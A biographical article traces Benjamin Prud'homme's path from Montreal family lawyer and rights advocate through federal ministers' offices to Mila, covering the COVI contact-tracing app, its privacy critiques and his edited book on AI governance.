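# Benjamin Prud'homme: a career from family law and human rights to vice-president of Mila

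## Family lawyer, rights advocate and ministerial adviser, 2010 to 2019

Benjamin Prud'homme is a Quebec lawyer and, as of December 2026, vice-president of policy, safety and global affairs at Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute. Mila is a non-profit research institute in Montreal founded by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. According to his Mila staff profile, *Benjamin Prud'homme*, he is in charge of the institute's work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer how people develop and use AI.

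Earlier in his career, Prud’homme worked in family courts and ministers' offices. *Mtre Benjamin Prud’homme* (Boivin-Breton, 2019), a profile by a fellow lawyer for the Bar of Montreal, gives the fullest account of those years. It is warm and relays his own view of his work, so it is more reliable on his posts and dates than on how much he achieved.

### Family law in Montreal

Prud'homme earned his law degree at the Université de Montréal, though Boivin-Breton does not give the year. He joined the Montreal firm Robinson Sheppard Shapiro as a student in 2010 and articled there, doing the supervised training that precedes admission to practice. In 2013 he joined the Quebec Bar and then the firm's family law team, where he stayed until October 2018.

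Boivin-Breton lists Prud'homme's main areas as divorce, separation, custody, support payments and human rights. Some of his cases involved complicated finances. Others raised questions of constitutional law or private international law, which determines which country's courts and laws govern a cross-border dispute. He often appeared before Quebec's Superior Court, which hears divorces, and its Court of Appeal. He credits two mentors at the firm, Lynne Kassie, whom he describes as an exceptional litigator, and Pascale Nolin, who became a Superior Court judge. Both let him act without a fee in cases he felt strongly about.

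He also began a master's degree in law while practising, but no source shows that he finished it. Boivin-Breton reports only that he started, and neither Mila's profile nor the OECD's later profile, *Benjamin Prud'Homme*, lists the degree.

The Young Bar of Montreal, which represents the city's lawyers with ten years or less in practice, named him its lawyer of the year in family law on 26 November 2015. According to the Jeune Barreau de Montréal's *Gala Les leaders de demain* (2015), nearly a hundred lawyers applied across seven categories. An independent committee of judges, academics and practitioners chose three finalists in each category, and the association's council of governors, which included the chief justices of the Federal Court and of Quebec's Court of Appeal, picked the winners. Social involvement was among the criteria, so his volunteering probably helped.

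Boivin-Breton adds that the magazine Lexpert named him a "Leading Lawyer to Watch" in 2018, a label from its directory of Canadian lawyers. The law firm Aird & Berlis (2018) listed one of its securities lawyers under the same label that year.

He told his profiler that he had loved private practice but did not miss the acrimony. He felt that other lawyers sometimes made matters worse when they should have been looking for a solution. A win in family court now seems bittersweet to him because the process scars both sides, who usually have to keep dealing with each other, especially if they have children. He concluded that they have every reason to settle. He also tried to be frank with clients about their cases, even if it meant they might hire someone else.

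### Volunteer work and the charter of values

His salary came from family litigation until 2018. His listed practice areas include human rights, but most of the rights work that Boivin-Breton describes was unpaid.

The longest commitment was to Québec inclusif, a non-profit that he co-founded in 2013 and served as vice-president until 2018. It came out of a dispute over the "charter of values" proposed that year by Quebec's minority Parti Québécois government, which would have barred public employees from wearing conspicuous religious symbols such as headscarves, turbans and kippas. The party presented the charter as a way to write secularism and equality into law, and some supporters defended it as a reaffirmation of Quebec's culture. Opponents believed it would make people choose between their faith and their jobs.

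Rémi Bourget, who became the group's president, had signed a manifesto for an inclusive Quebec in September. Eight days after the manifesto appeared, CIJA-Québec, a Jewish advocacy organisation, endorsed it in *La communauté juive organisée endosse le Manifeste pour un Québec inclusif* (2013), describing it as the work of academics and professionals from across the political spectrum. A month later, Quebec's human rights commission, the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse, concluded in *La Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la* (2013) that several of the government's proposals were contrary to the Quebec Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms.

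The government still tabled the charter as Bill 60 on 7 November. At a news conference the next day, Bourget complained that the party had ignored the public's response, according to CTV News' *Quebec Inclusif demands mobilization against charter*. The group considered the bill unconstitutional and the largest attack on freedom of religion in modern Quebec. Besides dress, the bill dealt with the religious neutrality of the state, equality between women and men, and requests for accommodation, as its full title shows in the brief by Koussens and St-Hilaire (2013), in *Consultation générale et auditions publiques sur le projet de loi n° 60*. They wrote on behalf of 66 professors and lecturers at the Université de Sherbrooke who opposed the bill.

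Bill 60 lapsed when the government called an election in March 2014, which the Parti Québécois lost in April. Québec inclusif was one of many opponents of the charter, and Bourget was its spokesman at the November news conference. Prud'homme's contribution is less clear, because Boivin-Breton gives his title and dates but not what he did. He stayed for four years after the bill lapsed.

Prud'homme was also a director and the treasurer of AIDS Community Care Montreal, a community organisation for people living with HIV, from 2014 to 2016. He was a director of Gender Creative Kids Canada, which supports transgender and gender-diverse young people, and acted as its counsel. Boivin-Breton, who gives no dates for that role, reports his view that young people who are questioning, non-binary or transgender still face discrimination and that an enormous amount remains to be done.

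She lists three more organizations without giving dates or duties: the Centre communautaire juridique de Montréal, which provides legal aid, the Mile End Legal Clinic, and an international association concerned with the life cycle of medicines. His connection with legal aid lasted, and Mila's profile lists him as vice-president of Legal Aid in Montreal.

### Into ministers' offices

By his own account, this unpaid work had become his priority by 2018, and he wanted a constructive way to move it forward. That October, he left the firm to advise Jody Wilson-Raybould, the federal minister of justice and attorney general.

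A ministerial adviser in Canada is a political appointee. The Prime Minister's 2015 guide for ministers calls such advisers "exempt" staff because the controls on public service hiring do not apply to them. Ministers have them so that they can get help from people who share their political commitment, alongside non-partisan advice from permanent officials. Advisers may review the department's briefings, help develop policy positions, draft speeches, deal with other ministers' offices or give specialist advice. They may also ask officials for information and pass on the minister's instructions, but they may not direct officials and have no legal authority to use the minister's powers.

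The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policies for Ministers' Offices* (2011) gives a fuller description of the policy adviser's job, which seems closest to his. The adviser works under the office's director of policy, reviews particular issues with the department, briefs the minister, coordinates with the Prime Minister's Office and consults outside groups. An adviser can therefore have considerable influence on a decision with almost no public record of it, since the minister signs and announces the result.

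The job is also insecure. Exempt staff are employees of the minister, who alone can hire them, as the federal immigration department, IRCC (2025), explained in a briefing for a new minister. When a minister leaves a portfolio, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat rules end the staff's employment after 30 days unless a minister reappoints them. Prud'homme faced this within months, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau moved Wilson-Raybould to veterans affairs on 14 January 2019 and gave the justice portfolio to David Lametti, a Montreal member of Parliament and former law professor (Canadian Lawyer, *New federal justice minister was law prof*). Prud'homme stayed on as an adviser to Lametti until March.

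According to Boivin-Breton, Prud'homme is proud of having worked on files about the rights of LGBTQ2 people while he was an adviser, and of having helped ease the rules on non-disclosure of HIV status and reform the Divorce Act. She does not say which LGBTQ2 files he worked on.

### Prosecutions for not disclosing HIV

Canada's Criminal Code has no HIV-specific offence. Prosecutors have charged people who did not tell a partner they had HIV with aggravated sexual assault, the most serious sexual offence in the Code, arguing that the silence can invalidate the partner's consent. In 2012, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Mabior* that people must disclose only before sex that poses a "realistic possibility" of transmission. It accepted that a low viral load together with condom use removed that possibility.

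Wilson-Raybould promised a review on 1 December 2016. The Department of Justice Canada published the resulting study, *Criminal Justice System's Response to Non-Disclosure of HIV*, a year later, drawing on work by the Public Health Agency of Canada. She signed an instruction to federal prosecutors on 30 November 2018, and it took effect on 8 December.

The text, the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Directive 5*, forbids prosecution if the person kept a viral load below 200 copies per millilitre of blood, and no longer requires that the person also used a condom. Prosecutors should also generally not proceed if the person's viral load was not suppressed but the person used a condom, had only oral sex or was taking treatment as prescribed, unless other risk factors were present. If they prosecute, they must use non-sexual offences when those better fit the wrongdoing, for example when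 the person was less blameworthy. They must also consider whether public health authorities had already provided services to the person.

According to the directive's preamble, HIV is first a public health matter, and prosecution is likely to fall disproportionately on Indigenous, gay and Black people, who are more likely than others in Canada to be living with the virus. The government also argued, in the Department of Justice Canada's *Attorney General of Canada to issue Directive Regarding Prosecutions of HIV Non-Disclosure* (2018), that over-criminalisation discourages people from seeking tests and treatment. The directive still allows prosecution where public health measures have failed and the sexual activity poses a risk of serious harm.

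"Easing the rules" is therefore a loose description, because the guidance on when to prosecute changed but the duty to disclose stayed as the Supreme Court had left it. The guidance covers federal prosecutors in the three northern territories, which had roughly 120,000 of Canada's 37 million people, and provincial prosecutors handle these cases elsewhere.

The dates also limit what Prud'homme can have done. He arrived in October 2018, nearly two years after the minister's promise and about ten months after the study, and she signed within two months of his arrival. The Department of Justice Canada credited consultation with advocates, academics, health professionals and the director of public prosecutions. The HIV Legal Network's *Moving to End Unjust HIV Prosecutions* (2018) pointed to years of advocacy by its staff and partner groups. An adviser could still have helped in those last two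 months, particularly one who had spent two years on the board of an HIV organisation, but the public documents do not record who did what inside the minister's office.

### The Divorce Act reform

Prud'homme had worked for years with the Divorce Act, the federal statute that governs the end of a marriage. The government introduced its reform, Bill C-78, on 22 May 2018, when he was still in private practice. The bill became law on 21 June 2019, about three months after he had left the justice minister's office. The Department of Justice Canada's *Legislative Background* gives both dates and notes that Parliament changed the bill before passing it. He was at Justice while the bill was before Parliament, so he could have worked on amendments or on briefings for the minister. Boivin-Breton says only that Prud'homme was happy to have had the opportunity to work on the reform.

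The legislation made the first substantive changes to federal family law in more than twenty years. It set out factors that courts must weigh when deciding a child's best interests and required them to consider family violence when settling parenting arrangements. The Department of Justice Canada's *New measures to strengthen family justice receive Royal Assent* (2019) also lists a right to divorce proceedings in either official language and several measures to reduce the need for court. Another stated aim was to reduce child poverty, and the bill amended two statutes on enforcing support payments. According to the department, five million Canadians separated or divorced between 1991 and 2011, and about 38 percent of them had a child together at the time.

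Most of the changes to the Divorce Act were to apply from 1 July 2020, but because of the COVID-19 pandemic, governments needed more time to rewrite regulations, forms and court rules. The changes took effect on 1 March 2021, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Government of Canada announces coming into force of Divorce Act amendments* (2021). The effort to keep families out of court matched the view Prud'homme had formed as a practising lawyer, but this is not evidence that he put it into the bill.

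### How governments decide, and the move to foreign affairs

He found the first months in politics hard because he had to prove himself from scratch in Ottawa, after working at a firm where colleagues, judges and clients knew his abilities. He told Boivin-Breton that he was most surprised by how complex and sometimes urgent government decisions are, which he had not known as a lawyer and thought was hard to see from outside. Even so, he called the job an exceptional opportunity to take part in decisions on human rights, including the right to equality.

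In March 2019 he moved to the office of Chrystia Freeland, then minister of foreign affairs, as her adviser on human rights and multilateral relations, which covers diplomacy through bodies such as the United Nations. Boivin-Breton does not name any files he worked on there or say when the job ended. Freeland left the foreign affairs portfolio on 20 November 2019, so under the 30-day rule his employment would end on 20 December unless a minister reappointed him.

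## Joining Mila and the COVI contact-tracing app, 2020

There is no public record of what Prud'homme did in the months after Freeland left foreign affairs in November 2019. He may have worked for another minister for a while or left government straight away. By spring 2020, he was at Mila.

His start date at Mila is also uncertain, because the institute does not seem to have announced his hiring. An archived Mila staff list has the date 10 March 2020 beside his name, but a colleague has the same date, so it may only be the day someone put several profiles online. He had certainly arrived by 8 May, when he and Bengio met outside researchers to discuss the institute's contact-tracing app.

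His earliest known job title at Mila is director of AI for Humanity, the department for AI ethics, public policy, learning and socially beneficial projects. The title appears in Mila's *Annual Report* (2020), which covers the year to 31 March 2020 but also mentions events from the following autumn, so he may not have held it from the start. Mila spent $135,650 on AI for Humanity in that financial year, less than 1 percent of its expenses.

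### How the app would have worked

When someone catches an infectious disease, health workers traditionally ask whom they have met and then warn those people. This process, called contact tracing, is slow, relies on memory and misses strangers, such as the person behind you in a supermarket queue. In early 2020, many governments hoped phones could automate part of it.

In a blog post on 23 March, Bengio proposed a contact-tracing app that used AI. Mila had the software firm Libéo build it, and Libéo's *COVI* describes a team of more than 20 people starting within days. *Montreal computer scientists expect to launch contact-tracing app* (Patriquin, 2020) reported on 9 April that an early version was less than a week away. On 18 May, Mila announced the app's name, COVI, and published a white paper on its design.

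Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2020) described the system in *COVI White Paper*. New users would answer questions about their age, sex and health, and the answers would stay on their phones by default. When two users came near each other, their phones would register the contact over Bluetooth. A machine-learning model on each phone would estimate how likely its user was to have caught the virus and how contagious they had been on each day of the past two weeks. It would base these estimates on the user's answers, any reported symptoms and the risk levels sent by other phones.

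If the estimate for a past day changed substantially, the phone would send the new risk level to every phone it had been near that day, and those phones would redo their own estimates. Suppose Alice spent a lot of time with Bob three days ago, and Bob's phone now calculates that he was probably infected and very contagious then. His phone would send hers an update, and her app would suggest that she see fewer people. She could act on this before she had any symptoms, and possibly before Bob had taken a test.

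Alice would never see a risk score, because people react to such numbers differently and sometimes badly. Instead, she would see advice that public health authorities had already approved. If her risk was high, that advice might include getting a test.

The model had learned from simulated data, so it needed real data to become accurate. Users could therefore choose to send their answers, symptoms and rough location to a central server under a pseudonym. The location would be no more precise than the first three characters of a postal code. Researchers would use this data to improve the risk model and to build a simulator of the epidemic, which health officials could use to compare policies, such as different ways of lifting a lockdown. The server would delete each user's data within 90 days, or sooner if the user withdrew consent.

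Most other tracing apps sent a simple exposure alert only after a user had tested positive, so they revealed nothing about people without a diagnosis. COVI would pass on information about people who had never taken a test, and Bengio and colleagues admitted that this created extra privacy risks. They thought earlier and more precise warnings justified these risks, since people can spread the virus for a couple of days before they feel ill.

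They also rejected centralized tracing, in which a public authority holds the records of who met whom. Some countries had compromised by having only people with a diagnosis upload their contacts. That would not have worked for COVI because nearly all its users would be sending risk messages, so the authority would have ended up with data on nearly everyone. Keeping the records on people's phones avoided this but left the government with less information for managing the epidemic.

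### The white paper and COVI Canada

The first version of the COVI white paper had 23 authors, including Prud'homme. The French edition, *Livre blanc de COVI* (Alsdurf, Bengio and colleagues, 2020), lists them alphabetically, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The later English version names six contacts for subjects such as privacy, public health and machine learning, and he is not one of them.

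The passages on human rights are closest to Prud'homme's background. Bengio and colleagues promised to offer the app in Indigenous languages, to involve Indigenous peoples and marginalized communities in all important decisions about it, and to prevent its data from being used for surveillance or punishment. Prud'homme could well have drafted some of this, but the authors also included Richard Janda, a law professor at McGill, and Max Jarvie of the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais.

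An independent non-profit, COVI Canada, was to run the app and manage the data users volunteered. Two former judges took charge of it on 26 May, according to Mila's *Louise Arbour and Louise Otis to head COVI Canada* (2020). Louise Arbour, a former Supreme Court of Canada judge and UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, became honorary president. Louise Otis, formerly of Quebec's Court of Appeal, became chair of the board. COVI Canada promised to store the data in Canada and never sell it or use it to enforce quarantine.

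### What any tracing app gives away

Prud'homme, Bengio, Ippolito and five others also wrote a letter, *Inherent privacy limitations of decentralized automatic contact tracing system*. They argued that any decentralized contact-tracing app must reveal some private information, however good its encryption. They published a revised version in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* on 25 June 2020.

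They begin by noting that such an app has to record a contact when two phones are within a few metres of each other. If one user's COVID-19 status later changes, it has to notify everyone that user met in the past 14 days and tell them the day of the meeting. Anyone who knows who was near a particular phone on that day may be able to work out who is ill.

A hotel, for example, could leave a phone running the app in every room. If the phone in Room 314 received an alert about 1 June, the hotel would only have to look up who slept there that night. The app's designers could try to stop this by allowing one account per real person, but a hotel with 1,000 rooms could get by with ten accounts. Ten employees would walk the corridors at night, each switching on their phone outside a different selection of doors. Ten phones that are either on or off make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, enough to give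 each room its own. If only employees 1, 3 and 5 later received an alert, the hotel would know which room it came from. (The method gets harder if several guests report at once, since their combinations overlap.)

An individual could use the same trick to find out when they were exposed, because a day has only 720 two-minute intervals. A large organization with phones all over a city might reconstruct a patient's route.

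In one respect, a decentralized app protects privacy better than human contact tracers, who learn the names and phone numbers of the people a patient has met. With the app, only the exposed person finds out about the exposure. Still, Bengio and colleagues accepted that someone who puts privacy above everything else would be right to reject contact-tracing apps.

Engineering could not remove the problem, so they turned to law and economics. Legislation could deter hotels and other businesses from identifying patients. A public health app could also give hotels approximate, de-identified information about local outbreaks, so they would have less reason to spy on their guests. Users also needed to know the risks before agreeing to take part.

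It was frank of them to publish this while promoting their own app. The problem would also have been wider with COVI than with a simple exposure alert, because a hotel could have learned something about guests who had never been tested.

Prud'homme may have contributed to the legal remedies, but the authors are again listed alphabetically and include two other lawyers. He did not co-write *The need for privacy with public digital contact tracing*, a related comment in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Bengio, Janda and colleagues (2020).

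### Objections and replies

The researchers who met Bengio and Prud'homme on 8 May belonged to OBVIA, a Quebec network that studies the social effects of AI and digital technology. OBVIA issued a first opinion on 3 June and a fuller version, *Analyse sur l'application de notification de contacts COVI* (Langlois, 2020), on 18 June. The fuller version includes Bengio's replies but not Prud'homme's contribution to the discussion.

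OBVIA's main doubt was whether the app would work, since the evidence came from simulations. People would go on infecting others if the model underestimated their risk, or isolate unnecessarily if it overestimated it. Bluetooth was a weak point because it was not designed to measure distance. A review in *The Lancet* had put the risk of transmission at about 13 percent within a metre and 3 percent beyond that, so small errors in measuring distance mattered.

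Bengio agreed that the results needed testing in a real trial. He argued that COVI handled poor measurements better than simple alerts did, because it combined many measurements into a graded warning instead of sending someone into quarantine based on one. This is a fair point against simple alerts, but it does not show that COVI's own estimates would have been accurate.

Another worry was that too few people would use the app. Simulations of ordinary tracing apps suggested that about 60 percent of people would have to use one to bring the epidemic under control, yet 23 percent of Quebecers had no smartphone, including 65 percent of those aged 75 and over, who were in the most danger from the virus. Bengio replied that the 60 percent figure came from studies of simple alerts, and that COVI could produce useful neighbourhood warnings with far fewer users.

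Langlois credited Mila with taking privacy seriously from the beginning but objected that one app was serving two purposes, warning individuals and collecting research data. Bengio answered that both depended on the same risk model, which could not work without training data, and that users could receive warnings without sharing their medical answers. A more practical danger was that someone could modify the app to log the time and place of every contact and so receive a daily health bulletin on their neighbours and colleagues. OBVIA called this a "Little Brother". The white paper had already acknowledged that technical measures could not prevent it.

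In Mila's *COVI*, addressed to the public, Bengio and Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, described all the data as anonymous. The white paper is more careful and calls the data on the server pseudonymized, which is a weaker protection. OBVIA warned that such data is still personal and that a leak could let others identify the people behind it.

The exchange on inclusion comes closest to Prud'homme's work. OBVIA wanted marginalized groups to have a say in the app's design. Bengio replied that COVI's leadership included a human rights lawyer whose mandate covered the inclusion of vulnerable people in building and governing the app. This sounds like Prud'homme, though Bengio didn't name the lawyer. OBVIA called the appointment a significant step but no substitute for consulting the groups directly. That seems right, since a lawyer can raise a community's likely concerns without knowing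 whether its members want the app.

OBVIA recommended a public debate before any government approved or rejected a tracing app. It also recommended a pilot project, independent audits, and a committee separate from Mila to decide how the non-profit should be run. Some OBVIA members saw the non-profit as protection against state surveillance, while others did not see why a private body should stand in for the government during a pandemic.

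The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit unconnected with Mila, published its critique, *Response to Mila's Proposal for a Contact Tracing App* (Cohen, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), on 9 June. The institute praised the risk analysis but pointed out that outsiders could not check the claims until Mila released the code and the simulated data. Mila had not shown that people would follow the app's advice, or named the community groups it had consulted. The institute also asked who would answer for the harm if the app wrongly told people they were at low risk.

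### The federal refusal

By then the federal government had decided not to adopt the app. Patriquin (2020), in *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute's COVID-19 contact-tracing app*, broke the news on 4 June, about two weeks after Mila had delivered a test version. An unnamed source gave him two reasons. The government was uneasy about how much data the app would collect, including age, gender, location and medical history, and several provinces preferred simpler tools that used Apple and Google technology and recorded only who had been near whom.

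This is one anonymous account, but it fits what Health Minister Patty Hajdu said that week about needing an app that Canadians would feel comfortable using. The published critiques probably had little influence on the decision, because OBVIA's first opinion came out only the day before the news and the others came later.

Pisano told Patriquin that Mila was "okay with that". Janda, who sat on the project's steering committee, compared COVI to Betamax, the video format that lost to VHS despite its reputation for better quality. In their 11 June statement, *Science and innovation in times of a pandemic*, Bengio and Pisano accepted the decision and called the public's concerns legitimate. They said the project had more than 50 contributors.

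Mila was still talking to the Quebec government in early June, but the talks were unsuccessful. In a note dated 14 July, Bengio and colleagues confirmed that they would not release COVI to the public, because competing apps would split the users that tracing depends on. They planned to publish the code for researchers and other governments. On 6 October, Quebec approved an app based on the Apple and Google technology (Hogue, 2022, *Analyse sociotechnique des applications de traçage de la COVID-19*).

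Bengio sounded less accepting by November. Georgina Post's *AI can help in fight against COVID-19* (2020) presented COVI's reception as an example of a belief that worried him, that all AI is troublesome. The reasons Patriquin had reported were narrower and concerned how much personal data COVI would gather when a simpler app was available.

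## Leading AI for Humanity at Mila, to 2023

After COVI, Prud'homme had to build up a very small department, although AI for Humanity's spending had more than doubled in the year to March 2020. The three projects Mila highlighted in its 2020 annual report all came from researchers. One used AI to visualize the effects of climate change, one looked for gender bias in written text, and one tried to detect political trolls on social media.

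By 27 January 2022, Prud'homme had risen from director to executive director, the title he has in Mila's *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022). Mila grew from 71 employees to 105 in a year, according to its *Impact Report 2021-22*.

### Policy and teaching

Anna Jahn joined in spring 2022 and became director of a new team for public policy and learning. She had spent five years at the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, where she ran leadership courses for policy makers, according to her Urban Economy Forum profile, *Anna Jahn*.

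That autumn, the department started TRAIL (Trustworthy and Responsible AI Learning), a five-week course that taught Mila's students to plan and run their research responsibly. The first group was full. The course met a clear need. AI experts told Lowey (2023, *Government needs to regulate AI and incentivize “socially beneficial” AI, researchers say*) that a student in Canada could finish a master's degree in AI without taking an ethics course.

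By April 2024, Mila also listed a version of TRAIL for industry, a summer school on AI and human rights, talks for federal civil servants, and advice for small companies that wanted to adopt AI responsibly. The AI4Good Lab taught machine learning to women and to transgender and non-binary people, who are underrepresented in the industry.

In October 2022, Mila and UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities, presented a white paper on local governments' use of AI. In spring 2023, the federal innovation department asked Mila to bring experts together to discuss what "psychological harm" could mean in Bill C-27, which included a proposed law on AI. Shalaleh Rismani led the resulting review of the research.

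Prud'homme took part in a United Nations project on what civil servants should know about AI. Mila lists him as an expert for the working group on AI capacity building of the Broadband Commission, a body that UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union set up to promote internet access. Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, and Pekka Lundmark, then head of Nokia, chaired the group. Its members interviewed policymakers, consulted experts in different regions and looked at what governments were already doing.

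The group published its report, the Broadband Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation*, on 19 September 2022. It sets out the skills that civil servants need to use digital tools, run digital projects and deal with difficult questions of governance, and makes nine recommendations to governments, universities and companies. The members wrote it together, and the Broadband Commission does not attribute its views to any individual, so Prud'homme's contribution is unknown. He knew the intended readers from working alongside civil servants in Ottawa.

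### Tools against sexism, trafficking and forced labour

The department's applied projects used AI on social problems, and Allison Cohen managed several of them. Jerome Solis, an engineer who had worked at the AI companies Element AI and Ada, joined in 2023 and became director of applied projects, according to MaRS's *Jerome Solis*. Most of the projects already existed when he arrived.

Biasly, which addressed gender bias, was one of the oldest projects. Four researchers, Yasmeen Hitti, Carolyne Pelletier, Andrea Eunbee Jang and Ines Moreno, were already working on it in 2020. They wanted to find gender bias in the text that AI systems learn from and remove as much of it as possible. "You have to explain to the computer what bias is," Hitti said in Mila's annual report. This meant labelling examples for an algorithm to learn from.

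Labelling is hard because sexism can be subtle and depends on context, so Mila hired linguists and gender studies experts to do it, as Lowey reported. The tool was meant to find misogynistic language, explain why it was offensive and help people remove it. The earlier plan in Mila's *Impact Report 2020-21* also covered racial bias. By April 2024, the team wanted to release its labelled examples to other researchers. Mila's description of the project included no figures on how well the tool worked.

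Infrared dealt with human trafficking. Reihaneh Rabbany, a computer scientist at McGill, led it with experts in cybercrime and criminology. Her team searched online advertisements for unusual patterns that could point to an organized group with several victims. Connected advertisements can suggest that the same people are behind them, even though each one may reveal very little. The team also consulted lawyers, ethicists and survivors of trafficking, which was sensible because a false alarm could draw police attention to someone uninvolved. Mila said in 2024 that Infrared could lead to more people getting help, but reported no cases in which it had.

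Another project, AI against Modern Slavery, dealt with the statements that some countries require companies to publish on what they are doing to keep forced labour out of their supply chains. There are too many statements for campaigners to check by hand, so Mila worked with The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, on software to read them and assess whether they met the legal requirements. Walk Free, an international human rights group, supported the work. The software could find missing disclosures, but a company that filed a complete statement could still have forced labour in its supply chain.

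The Legal AI Databank was closest to Prud'homme's profession. Mila's *2021-2022 Summary of AI Adoption Activities* described the databank's purpose as helping lawyers, judges and campaigners hold AI developers accountable for human rights abuses. By 2024, Mila described it more mildly as a search engine for trends in AI law, built on OECD data.

Prud'homme was responsible for the department, but Mila's accounts of these projects name other people as the ones running them.

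### Making *Missing Links in AI Governance*

His own best-documented work from these years is a book he edited with Catherine Régis and Golnoosh Farnadi. Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal. In January 2022 she became co-chair of the responsible AI working group at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that then had 25 members. Prud'homme publicly welcomed her appointment. Farnadi, a computer scientist then at the business school HEC Montréal, studies how to make algorithms fair.

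Mila produced the book with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Mila had already helped lead a public consultation in 2020 for UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, which the agency's 193 member states adopted in 2021.

UNESCO (2021) posted the partners' open call for contributions on 31 March 2021, and Mila (2021) posted it on 15 April. Submissions were due by 2 May. Mila's impact report for 2020-21 dates the call a year earlier, which must be a mistake, since the book also gives 2021. The call invited academics, civil society, artists and AI experts to write about "blind spots" in AI policy. Mila expected to publish the results in 2021, but the book was not published until March 2023.

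The French edition kept the original image of blind spots in its title, *Angles morts*, while the English edition was called *Missing Links in AI Governance*. In it, Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi (2023) explain that they wanted to move the discussion from what people already knew about AI to what they did not, which were the missing links. They also asked for practical proposals and wanted the book to include opposing views.

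Amanda Leal, a researcher in Prud'homme's department, coordinated the work. Vanessa Dreier, Sasha Rubel and Charline d'Oultremont are also credited as editors. Quebec's ministry of international relations and its public research fund helped pay for the book.

The book has 18 chapters. In one, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Joy Buolamwini argue that independent auditors should have legal protection when they examine AI systems, and that companies and governments should have to disclose their use of these systems. Farnadi, Leal and Rebecca Salganik interviewed seven experts and concluded that, without agreed standards, AI companies were writing and enforcing their own ethical rules. Régis and Nathalie Voarino wrote about conflicts between ethical principles when people use AI in a pandemic, a subject Mila knew well after COVI. Other chapters cover Indigenous rights, LGBTI people,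 autonomous weapons and the concentration of power in large AI companies.

The editors say they selected all 18 from the open call, but each of the three main editors co-wrote a chapter, and Kate Crawford's comes from her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*. So the collection was less of an outside view of the field than the call might suggest.

Prud'homme was also the first-named organizer of a workshop on the book for the 2022 Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. IGF (2022) published the proposal for an hour-long round table with Régis, Farnadi and Prateek Sibal of UNESCO as speakers. The other organizers were Jahn, Leal, d'Oultremont and Sibal. The organizers wanted to discuss how AI governance could include minorities and people in poorer countries. Farnadi was to explain why fairness, which researchers can define mathematically, also depends on where people use a system.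 The proposal used "missing links" more narrowly, to mean the gaps between how developers build AI and the conditions in which others use it.

The book launch took place at Mila on 20 March 2023, with a public conversation between Bengio and Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California and Microsoft. They discussed what AI could do for medicine and environmental science, its biases, and the need for regulation, according to Mila (2023). Prud'homme said the book's contributors were sometimes optimistic and sometimes disagreed. He hoped the book would help people think about the role they wanted AI to play, and stressed the need for regulation.

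### The argument for public investment

Prud'homme's own chapter, *Innovation ecosystems for socially beneficial AI* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), is mainly about funding. He wrote it with Bengio, Cohen, Leal and Noah Oder, a master's student. They argue that governments either fund the AI industry in general or try to stop harmful uses. The missing link they identify is government attention to useful AI that no company has a reason to build, which they say gets too little.

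They borrow a three-part definition of "AI for social good". A project must aim to solve or prevent problems for people or nature, or enable development that is better for society or the environment. In either case, it must not create new harms or worsen existing inequalities. They suggest using the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover areas such as health and education, to identify suitable subjects.

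Their main example is antibiotics. Bacteria evolve resistance to existing drugs, and resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. They cite a forecast of 10 million deaths a year by 2050. New antibiotics would be enormously valuable, but drug companies have little reason to develop them.

Suppose a company makes a drug against a newly resistant strain. At first, few people carry the strain, so few need the drug. If the drug works, it stops the strain from spreading and keeps its own market small. Doctors also hold new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant to them, and antibiotics sell at low prices. The drug would make money once the strain had spread widely, but by then it would be too late to start developing it, because development takes about ten years.

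AI could make the search for new drugs faster and cheaper by examining far more molecules. Bengio and colleagues see three obstacles. Companies keep their data secret, start-ups and poorer countries lack AI experts, and university labs are often too small. Universities also let researchers choose their own topics, which suits exploration better than reaching a particular goal.

The chapter compares this market failure to the "tragedy of the commons", which the economist William Forster Lloyd described in 1833. Each farmer gains by putting more cattle on a shared pasture, so together they ruin it unless they agree on rules. The comparison is loose because Lloyd's farmers overuse a resource that already exists, while drug companies fail to create one that would mostly benefit other people. Limits on use would help the farmers, but they wouldn't provide the money that new antibiotics need.

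The proposals mostly involve spending money. They draw on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that governments paid for early, risky research in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology before private investors came in. But current AI subsidies often cover only part of a company's research costs. Because the company pays the rest, it will only take on projects that it expects to be profitable.

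They make seven recommendations to governments:

- Teach digital skills widely, and train AI specialists to think about the social effects of their work.
- Support research on socially important uses of AI, from basic science through to adoption by industry.
- Build centres of excellence in research and training, which countries with few resources could share.
- Fund every stage of development, and judge the results by their social and environmental benefits as well as their economic ones.
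- Help start-ups that work on social problems, and connect them with larger companies.
- Pay for research that has great social value but little commercial value, with independent international bodies directing the most expensive work.
- Encourage organisations to share data while protecting privacy, for example by requiring companies that win public AI contracts to publish the datasets they create.

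### Problems with the proposals

The antibiotics example is good evidence that markets can fail, but weaker evidence that AI is the answer. According to the chapter, companies avoid developing antibiotics mainly because a new one would sell too little. Cheaper discovery would let a company break even on lower sales, but it would not increase sales. Paying companies regardless of how much they sell seems a more direct solution. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that Sweden, Germany and the United States were already testing new ways of paying for such drugs, and that governments had invested in several research funds. They do not explain why these efforts were insufficient or what AI funding would add.

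They also put a lot of trust in governments. A government can back the wrong technology or favour projects that will produce results before the next election. To guard against the second danger, they want independent bodies with long time horizons and public reporting to direct the largest investments. They say less about how a government should stop funding a failing project.

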